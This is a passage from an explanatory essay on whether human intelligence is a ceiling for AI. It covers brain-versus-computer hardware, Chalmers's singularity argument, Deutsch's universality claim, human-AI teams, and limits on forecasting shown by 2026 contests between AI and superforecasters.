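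| Top signal speed | 120 metres per second | 300 million metres per second |
| Greatest width if signals must cross and return within 10 milliseconds | 60 centimetres | 1,500 kilometres |
| Power | About 20 watts | Hundreds of megawatts for a large data centre |
| Working memory | Four or five items | As much as the builder installs |

The ratio in the first row is ten million to one. The brain makes up for slow parts by running nearly 100 billion of them at once. This works well for tasks such as recognising a face, but much less well for long calculations, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Anything a person does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence. Even so, the ratio overstates the difference, because a neuron may combine thousands of inputs before it fires, and a processor core needs many cycles to do the same.

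Figures for human and computer memory are hard to compare. A single item in human working memory can be as complex as a familiar chess position, and Bostrom warns against comparing working memory directly with a computer's memory chips. Estimates of human long-term memory also vary widely. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult has stored about a billion bits, while Hofman puts capacity at the equivalent of about ten trillion bits, ten thousand times as much.

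The brain is very energy-efficient. A 200-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains, though it may be serving a great many people at once. Genewein and colleagues list energy use as a possible disadvantage of digital minds, since analog computation, which works with continuously varying quantities instead of bits, could in principle use less energy. High energy costs could make a superhuman machine too expensive to run for most purposes, but they don't make one impossible, since a power station can supply a machine with far more energy than a body can supply to a brain.

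Nor is the brain near the physical minimum for energy, as far as one can tell. By a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Cochrane and colleagues assume $10^{14}$ synapses (the junctions between neurons) and a rate of about 100 bits per second. If every synapse handled information at that rate, 20 watts would come to

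$$\frac{20}{10^{14} \times 100} = 2 \times 10^{-15} \text{ joules per bit}$$

That is roughly 700,000 times Landauer's minimum. The figure is very rough because a synapse may do more than one bit's worth of work at a time, but even if it is a thousand times too high, the brain still uses about 700 times the minimum. In Amara's transcript of the 2015 talk, Bostrom says that the ultimate limits on information processing are far higher in machines than in biological tissue.

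### How digital minds could do better

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers get more powerful.

One advantage machines have is faster input and output. A language model can take in several books in seconds, so it could read everything ever published on a rare disease before suggesting a diagnosis. This speed helps most when the answer is already written down. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence thinks it may also do some harm, because people take in and give out information so slowly that they have to form compact ideas about the world and each other, and a machine without that limit may never need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

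Internal processing can also speed up, either because each step runs faster or because the system follows many lines of thought at once, so it can check more possibilities before a deadline. Larger working memory helps too. Someone reviewing a long contract reads it clause by clause and can miss a contradiction between pages 12 and 340 because they never have both clauses in mind at once. A system that holds the whole contract in memory is more likely to notice it.

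The ability to move between machines doesn't improve a single thought, but it lets a mind keep what it has learned when better hardware comes along. People can't transfer to a new brain at sixty. Exact copying saves training. Every human surgeon starts as a baby and needs about three decades of upbringing and education, whereas a copy of a trained system has all of its skills at once. A developer can also save a copy, try a risky change and go back if it fails. (Running large numbers of copies together raises separate questions about coordination.)

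The last advantage is shared experience. When one copy learns something, its records can help train the others, and identical systems can also pool the changes that training makes to their parameters. Genewein and colleagues add that watching someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to decide. If a doctor gives a drug only to the sickest patients, the records will show that people who took it died more often, and a system trained on those records could wrongly conclude that the drug causes deaths.

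### Speed, number and quality

Most of these advantages would give a mind more speed or more copies. It would then have the same thoughts sooner, or more thoughts at once, which isn't the same as thinking better. *Superintelligence 5* points out that extra copies help only with tasks that can be divided into parts, and that communication between the parts adds overhead. Better thinking would mean reaching conclusions that the original mind would never have reached, or not in any realistic amount of time.

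Speed alone can make a mind much more capable. A person who thought ten million times faster would get almost four months of thinking into each second. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. He suggests that this being would be about as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if its methods were no better than ours. The example is extreme, since fitting five years into a second would require thinking about 160 million times faster, and the being would also have to do the work of hundreds of people.

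It also leaves out the factories. Much of the Manhattan Project's time went into producing uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking wouldn't have made the plants run faster. *Superintelligence 6* attributes the general objection to the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects faster thought to be held back by slower processes before long. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that predates the book of that name, takes nearly the opposite view and calls human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops. Who is right probably varies by field. Mathematicians need almost nothing except thought, while someone testing whether a drug extends life has to wait for people to grow old.

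Faster hardware alone improves thinking less than one might expect. A chess program that examined every line of play would need about 30 times the work to look one move further ahead. Since $30^{4.7}$ is about ten million, a machine ten million times faster would see fewer than five moves further. Genewein and colleagues say that adding computation to this kind of brute-force search fails in practically every domain except toy ones, and that breakthroughs come from searching more cleverly. AlphaZero, for example, beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

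The history of computing supports the view that fast hardware alone doesn't produce intelligence. A home computer of the early 1980s ran at about a million cycles per second, five thousand times a neuron's top firing rate, but couldn't tell a cat from a dog. Today's AI systems have large hardware advantages over the brain and still have gaps in their abilities. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, says in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025) that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. He also says that AI systems had trouble counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram and were poor at learning new skills over a long period, though he expected these problems to be solved within a few years. In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues still listed continual learning among the practical weaknesses of current models, along with very long tasks and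 robust planning.

One advantage in Bostrom's 2014 list does concern the quality of thinking. Seeing feels easier than geometry homework, although it takes far more computation, because brains have specialised machinery for vision and none for geometry. A mind with similar machinery for engineering or programming might solve a difficult design problem as easily as we recognise a friend. Nobody knows how to build such machinery deliberately, but the example illustrates what "better thinking" could mean. Some philosophers argue that no such difference in kind is possible, because human reasoning is already universal.

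### Chalmers's argument

The evolutionary argument and the hardware figures suggest that better minds than ours are possible. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) tried to answer whether anyone could build one, using an argument with three premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

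1. *Equivalence:* there will be AI.
2. *Extension:* if there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. *Amplification:* if there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Every premise also applies only if nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build the next system, stops intelligent beings from using their abilities. After hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article for IEET that Chalmers had left his main terms undefined and given no reasons for his premises. The paper supplies definitions and reasons, though it mostly takes for granted that intelligence can be measured and compared.

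*Equivalence.* The main support for this premise is that the brain seems to be a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose and others have argued that no ordinary computer could do this. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build another kind of machine that uses whatever physical processes the brain uses. This wouldn't work if thinking depended on something non-physical that nobody can copy, which Chalmers considers unlikely but doesn't rule out.

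A second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve on only one planet in a trillion, and anyone wondering about it would still live on such a planet. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce. Intelligence in distant relatives such as the octopus is better evidence, because humans could have existed without it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers accepted that this problem and doubts about the complexity of evolution were enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

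The extension premise matters most for whether human level is a ceiling. Chalmers argues that people will build AI by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. By that definition, they can then build AI+, so the argument depends on whether the method really is extendible. Some methods aren't. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but nobody knows how to improve it to get cleverer babies. Making brain simulations more accurate wouldn't be enough either, because even a perfect simulation would only be as clever as the brain it copied. Machine learning looks more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

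Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power of new hardware grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year for the same money, that spending grows by about 2.5, and that better algorithms multiply the effect by 3. Together, these amount to roughly a tenfold increase every year. It is less certain how much the extra computation will improve AI systems. A system that learns by imitating human writing becomes more like the people who wrote it as its imitation improves, and it isn't obvious that more of the same training would take it past them. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because it learned from game results.

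Chalmers considers the objections that no system could be more intelligent than humans and that our ability to build minds runs out at exactly our own level. He finds neither very plausible, and either would be a remarkable coincidence. If AI systems learn from people, that would explain a stall near human level without any coincidence. But this would limit only one training method, and developers could avoid it wherever systems can learn from something other than human judgement.

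The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. As Chalmers replied, this premise only requires a method that can be extended from average human intelligence to slightly above the highest human level. McDermott doubted that AI++ is possible, but agreed that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that could produce a civilization were also the highest possible.

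Another critic, Selmer Bringsjord, argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, so AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that a more intelligent system needn't belong to a more powerful class. If human brains are ordinary computers in this sense, so are mouse brains, and a mouse and Einstein belong to the same class despite their difference in intelligence. Bringsjord's argument doesn't rule out systems in that class that are more intelligent than Einstein.

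For amplification, Chalmers relies on Good's idea of machines that design better machines, and assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase, because $1.1^{49} \approx 107$. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never gets much above 21%.

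McDermott also raised this possibility. Chalmers replied that the argument stipulates a minimum gain at every step. This is true, but it leaves open whether that minimum would hold in practice. Chalmers offers some support by comparing Turing with an average person. The difference in their abilities was modest on the scale of all possible minds, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. A single comparison can't settle how returns behave far above human level, and Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the issue. Shrinking returns would be a serious problem for anyone who expects AI++, but they wouldn't make human intelligence the limit, because even a series of gains that stops at 21% starts from a machine that is already more intelligent than any person.

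## Whether human reasoning with tools is already unlimited

Some critics accept that machines can have far better hardware than brains but deny that this could give them a higher kind of mind. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, argues that people can in principle understand anything any other being could. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people extend their abilities with tools, including AI.

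### Deutsch's universality argument

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine could imitate any other by reading that machine's rules from its own tape. A system is Turing-complete if it can do the same, which means it can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and an endless supply of paper is Turing-complete, because each step requires only reading a symbol, looking up a rule and writing another symbol.

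In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, David Deutsch treats hardware and software separately. On hardware, he claims that brains are Turing-complete, so only speed and memory limit which programs they can run, and people can add more of both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he says, other people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

The software question is whether some ideas would still be beyond us. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might have brains suited to ideas we could never grasp, just as apes don't grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that any special brain part that made this possible would be a computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain, so engineers could build an artificial part that computes the same signals and connect it to a human brain. He concludes that humans and AGIs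 can in principle do all the same kinds of thinking.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that more than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, apart from people with brain defects. He said the others lack knowledge and a way of thinking, which they could acquire if they wanted to enough. He guessed that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. If an ape's brain has the same potential range as ours, minds with the same range can still differ enormously in what they achieve.

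### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Two AI researchers argued publicly about a similar claim in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, then at Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. He said people are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

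Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he said that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, and that in theory such a system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and the Boeing 747.

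Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt it is obvious that brains are even approximately Turing-complete. They argue that even if brains are, people have finite memory, time and attention and can therefore handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". In their view, we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots.

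People can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on 30 yes-or-no facts has to cover $2^{30}$ combinations, so writing down a rule with no pattern takes about a billion bits. That is as much as an adult has stored over a lifetime, according to an estimate that Bostrom cites. Machines can't handle much larger rules of this kind, because one based on 300 facts would take about $10^{90}$ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all the problems that people can't handle have no pattern in this sense, and no machine will ever handle them either. Chess is a better example of a human limitation, because its rules fit on a page, people care about it and machines play it much better.

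The two sides disagree about whether to call humans general, but neither treats human ability as a limit. Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialised systems over general ones, but they want AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do.

### Calculations that take longer than a lifetime

A person who can follow every step of a program may still take far too long to finish it. In its match against AlphaZero, Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second. If a person worked through the same program on paper at one minute per position, which is very fast for such a complicated formula, one second of Stockfish's work would take 60 million minutes, or 114 years without sleep. The resulting moves could beat any world champion, but the three hours that Stockfish had for a game would take the person over a million years, and they would die before working out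 the first move.

Let $H_T(t)$ be the best score that a person with pencil and paper can reach on a task $t$ in time $T$. Universality implies at most that $H_T(t)$ approaches the best possible score $M(t)$ as $T$ grows without limit. In the argument about superintelligence, the human score $H(t)$ is limited to the time a task allows, such as a few hours for a chess game or a day for an urgent diagnosis. Deutsch could therefore be right about universality even if machines come to outperform people at virtually everything.

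Deutsch acknowledges that within the age of the universe we couldn't solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are $19!/2$ possible routes, or about $6 \times 10^{16}$, and checking one per second would take almost two billion years.

But a better method, known since the 1960s, finds the best way to visit small groups of cities and builds longer routes from those. It takes roughly $20^2 \times 2^{20}$ steps, or about 420 million, which someone could finish in just over 13 years at one step per second. A Turing-complete system can run either method, but we can't tell from its universality whether it would ever find the better one. A person could in principle find it by trying every possible program, but that search could take far longer than checking all the routes. One mind can therefore be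 much better than another at finding methods even though both can carry out the same ones.

Deutsch's answer would be to give people more hardware. An implant that ran Stockfish and passed on the moves would let its owner play superhuman chess without understanding the position any better. If the hardware instead added speed and memory to the person's own thinking, the person might well understand the position, but would then have a mind far more capable than any human's today. Patel doubted that anyone could expand brains so easily. Even if they could, this would make humans superhuman, and it wouldn't show that present human ability is the limit.

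### Tools and culture

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, that biology does not constrain human ability. They point out that people today have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and technology let them alter the planet's climate. Compared with people who had neither, they write, modern humans are in a sense already superintelligent. They would therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which an AI could be more intelligent than those people.

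The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to copying. People learn skills from one another, sometimes improve them slightly and pass them on, so a group builds up methods that no member could have invented alone. Larger and better-connected groups accumulate more methods because more people can make and learn improvements.

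One of Henrich's examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which set out to cross Australia in 1860. When their supplies ran low on the way back, the explorers turned to nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely after careful preparation. The explorers didn't follow the full procedure, and they wasted away even though they had plenty of nardoo. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they hadn't grown up learning how to prepare nardoo.

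Henrich's account is a good reason not to judge human ability by what one person can do alone. But it doesn't show that people have an advantage over machines, because language models also learn from humanity's accumulated writing and can use calculators, search engines and other programs.

The writer Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good as possible at forecasting. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never claimed it had. They argued that people keep getting better through training and tools, and that advances in AI can improve both people who use AI and AI alone. This answers Alexander's point about biology, but it doesn't explain why people with AI should keep up with AI alone.

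People who use an AI as a tool can always tie with it by copying its answers, as a chess player can with an engine, but a six-year-old could do that too. Comparing them with the AI alone is informative only if they contribute something the AI lacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and they are concerned with keeping people in control of what it does. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote lecture at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan described a race between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone. He hopes people will win it and reach what he calls "co-superintelligence". He thinks this will take political effort as well as skill, and allows that it might become impossible in some distant future.

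### Chess teams

People working with chess engines used to play better than the engines alone. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), teams of people and programs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in "freestyle" tournaments from 2005 to 2008. The human players said they had learned where their judgement was better than the program's, even though the program was superhuman overall.

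There is much less sign today that human judgement adds to what engines can do. In correspondence chess, as The Spectator Australia explains, players may use engines freely and think about a move for days or weeks. If human judgement still added much, the players with the best judgement should win some games. But by one count, the correspondence world championship that began in 2022 had produced 126 draws and no wins. This may be partly due to the game itself, because if engines can already hold a draw against anything, a human partner could find slightly better moves without changing a result.

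Jon Edwards, who won an earlier correspondence championship, believes he did contribute. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he says that the new opening moves and long-term manoeuvres in his games were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He finds engines weak at long-term planning in positions with a fixed structure, which is consistent with Stockfish misjudging the blocked position. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, concede that human chess players "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI".

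Shoresh simulated teams that combined Leela, a strong engine that learned by self-play, with Maia, a program that imitates human players, and concluded that such teams still have a lot of potential in principle. It is hard to know which partner to trust in a given position. A network that Shoresh trained without any chess expertise made this choice better than a chess expert did. So a person may not be the best judge of when to use humanlike moves, even if those moves can still help an engine.

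Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because it rewards fast calculation. They expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks. They think trained people are already close to the limit at forecasting and persuasion, for example.

### When teams beat AI alone

A simple calculation shows why it gets harder to help an AI as it improves. Suppose that an AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and that a person checks every answer. The person corrects a share $c$ of the AI's mistakes but also spoils a share $d$ of its correct answers. The team is then right in a share

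$$a + (1-a)c - ad$$

of cases, so it beats the AI alone only if $(1-a)c$ is greater than $ad$.

If the AI is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a doctor corrects 40% of its mistakes, the doctor fixes 20 cases. Together they are more accurate than the AI alone as long as the doctor spoils fewer than 20 of the 950 correct answers, or about 2%. If the AI is right in 990 cases, the same doctor fixes only 4 and has to spoil fewer than 4 of the correct answers, or about 0.4%. A doctor who improves the first system's results could easily make the second's worse.

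In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out the conditions in more detail and apply them to seven clinical case studies. They found that a large advantage for the AI can also make people correct it less often, which they call a "dominance trap". In the formula above, $c$ would then fall as $a$ rises. But teams could still do better than either partner when people and the AI made mistakes on different cases, even if people sometimes followed the AI's bad advice.

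Experiments on other tasks mostly show the same difficulty. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Teams did better than people alone by about 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner alone by about 0.35 standard deviations. An earlier review by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the earlier review, teams beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the stronger partner, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

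These averages don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim is about trained people. Many of the experiments used online crowdworkers, who tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. The results also vary widely between experiments. Teams did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may have differed in other ways too. Their review covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the AI systems in them are probably weaker than current ones. By the calculation above, stronger systems would leave less for a human partner to add.

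Some teams of a person and an AI do better than the AI alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an experiment on managing stock, in which a standard formula provided the starting point for each decision. In one version a person then made the decision, in another a language model did, and in a third the model went first and a person made the final decision. The model and person together scored about 10% higher than the better of the other two. The experiment used only three sets of demand figures, so it's hard to tell from it how common such gains are. A person can help by knowing something that the model doesn't. For example, a shop manager who has heard that a festival is coming to town can increase an order that the AI has set too low, but the manager could also just tell the AI about the festival.

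## How much room lies above human performance

The best possible score at a task limits how far a machine can outperform people. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a machine can't play it better. In chess, human play was far enough from perfect that the best human would now score only about one point in a hundred games against engines. For most intellectual work, nobody knows the best possible score, so we can only estimate how far a superintelligence could outperform people.

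Headroom can be small for two opposite reasons. Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe or reading clear print aloud. Others are so hard that not even a superintelligence could do them well, such as guessing fair coin tosses, where it would be right half the time. Easy tasks are simple to recognise because people rarely make mistakes at them, but it is much harder to tell whether a task is impossible or people are just bad at it. For thousands of years doctors could do little about most infections, which might have looked like a limit of medicine until antibiotics arrived.

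### Predicting chaotic systems

Long-range weather forecasting is the standard example of a task that is too hard for anyone. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. Suppose that errors double every day, that the initial error is $\varepsilon$, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $E$. The forecast is then useful for

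$$T = \log_2 \frac{E}{\varepsilon}$$

days. Instruments that are a thousand times more accurate replace $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon/1000$, which adds $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ days. Another ten days take another factor of a thousand, so an extra month would require instruments a billion times better. The real atmosphere is even less forgiving, since errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in whole storms.

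Cleverness alone can't get around this, because $T$ depends on the measurements. A smarter forecaster could still make better use of existing measurements and fix mistakes in the computer model that projects them forward. So there is probably some room to improve forecasts of the weather a week ahead, and almost none to improve forecasts for a particular day next year.

Chaos rules out detailed predictions, but averages often remain predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on 14 June next year, but old records give a good estimate of how many wet days June will have. Chaos also matters less to someone who can act. It is very hard to predict which way a broom standing on its end will fall, but most people can keep one upright on their palm by watching it and moving their hand, because each correction removes the error before it grows. A machine might have little advantage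 over people at predicting an economy two years ahead but a large one at running a power grid, where it can measure and correct many times a second.

### Irreducible error

For events such as elections, forecasters give probabilities, and the most common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, this is the average of $(o-p)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Tetlock's contest counted the errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

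Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. A forecaster who says $p$ has an expected score of

$$0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2 = 0.21 + (p-0.7)^2$$

Suppose that, given the available information, an event has a 70% chance of happening, and forecasts are graded by the Brier score, which is the squared error, so lower is better. The best forecast is 0.7, with an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22, and a forecast of 1 has 0.30. The 0.21 is irreducible error, which no forecaster can remove without learning more about the event. Being wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, so if human experts usually come that close, an AI with the same information can hardly improve on their scores.

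Even a small improvement can be worth a lot of money, though. Suppose a prediction market charges 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens. A buyer who knows that the true probability is 0.7 makes an average profit of 10 cents per contract, or about 17%. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander describes meeting the founder of a company whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander attributes such results partly to speed and diligence, since an AI can search hundreds of markets for badly priced bets every week.

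What counts as the true probability also depends on what the forecaster can know. Suppose that a bill has a 0.7 chance of passing, given everything in the newspapers, and that the outcome depends mostly on one small party. If the party has privately decided to support the bill, the chance is 0.95, and if not, it is 0.45. The two cases are equally likely. A forecaster who finds out which one is true has an expected score of

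$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 \times 0.05) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.45 \times 0.55) \approx 0.15$$

Error that looked irreducible to newspaper readers has fallen from 0.21 to 0.15. In 1973 Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into three parts, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses to grade teams of language models. *Uncertainty* is the error that comes from the event itself, here 0.21. *Resolution* is the reduction in error from telling likely cases apart from unlikely ones, here about 0.06. *Reliability* is the penalty for giving probabilities that don't match how often the event happens, such as the 0.01 for saying 0.6.

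A machine that reads every local newspaper and regional poll could therefore beat people who already make the best possible use of what they read. But reading can't reveal facts that don't exist yet, such as a decision the party's leaders haven't made.

### Limits that apply to any machine

Genewein and colleagues list several kinds of limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. The physical ones are very far above the brain. They include the speed of light and Landauer's minimum for energy, which the brain exceeds by a factor of perhaps 700,000. Bremermann's limit caps computation at about $10^{50}$ bits per second per kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. For an object like the brain, the cap is roughly $10^{42}$ bits, while Hofman estimated the brain's capacity at about $10^{13}$ bits. Nobody expects to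 build a computer near the Bremermann or Bekenstein limits, but they show that physics has no special boundary at the level of the brain.

The slowness of physical processes matters much more in practice. A plant breeder who needs eight generations of wheat has to wait for each one to grow, and a superintelligence that chose every cross perfectly might still need five generations. For work like this, the room for improvement depends on how much of the time people waste on poor choices.

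Logic sets limits of a different kind. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that if a computer can list a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, some true statements about arithmetic can't be proved from them. No program can solve Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. People have no known method that works in every case either. We can learn little from these results about any particular case. For example, nobody knew whether a program searching for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would ever stop until mathematicians proved the theorem, which showed that it wouldn't.

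Complexity theory deals with problems that a computer could solve eventually but perhaps not in a reasonable time. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, takes work that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Machines still passed the best humans, because beating a person doesn't require perfect play. Genewein and colleagues note more generally that such limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation.

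Ordinary cases of the travelling salesman problem can be much easier than the worst case. The method that would take a person 13 years for 20 cities takes less than half a second on a computer that does a billion steps per second, but the same computer would need about 89 years for 50 cities. Yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians used a program called Concorde to prove that a tour through 85,900 points, taken from a microchip layout, was the shortest possible. The program exploited regularities in those points that the worst case lacks.

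Hard problems give diminishing returns to computing power, as chess does. If the work of finding the shortest route through a set of cities doubles with each extra city, a computer a billion times faster can handle only about 30 more. But people can't solve the worst cases either. In practice they must be solving easier cases or using rules of thumb, and machines can do both.

Some limits of this kind are also only conjectures. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it that AI systems produced in 2026. Even the firmly established limits don't settle many practical questions. For example, Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that one can't easily work out from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

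### A prediction that people are already near the limit

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think AI has little room to surpass people at either task because both have a high irreducible error and people are already close to that limit. They admit the prediction isn't fully precise, because it's unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience when persuading someone.

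In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at human level. The group, which expects much faster AI progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, doubts that forecasting has a single human level. Tetlock began formally testing forecasters in the 1980s and later identified superforecasters who beat the previous best. Around 2015, the forecasting website Metaculus developed better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Someone trying to place the limit would presumably have put it at professional pundits in 1980 and at individual superforecasters in 2010.

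This history is good evidence that the earlier supposed limits were wrong. If a team does better than its best member using the same public information, that member had not reached the limit. The history doesn't show how much room remains above today's best teams, since a run of improvements can end at any point. The AI Futures Project partly concedes this, saying that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that forecasting may not have much room left for improvement.

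### Forecasting contests in 2026

AI forecasters have recently caught up with very good human ones. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead of the best language models by 0.017 Brier points, about as much as the models had improved in a year. It estimated that the models would draw level in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

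In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the systems and the superforecasters had answered different questions, and the comparison depended on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

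Two critics doubted that the result showed equal skill. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market overreacts. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders largely ruled out further interest rate rises, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, and it says it has made few of its own comparisons with AI. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, examined all 527 ForecastBench entrants and found none that reliably beat the market price it had been given. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The test may therefore be a poor measure of either's skill on questions that come with a market price.

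Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving professional forecasters and bots the same questions in the same season. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast, does the same for the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026) published the latest scores on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A negative score means the professionals did better, and zero means the teams did equally well.

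| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals | Statistically clear human win |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A difference as small as the last one could easily be luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. For the 99 shared questions in the spring match, Metaculus reports a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 for the average score. The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

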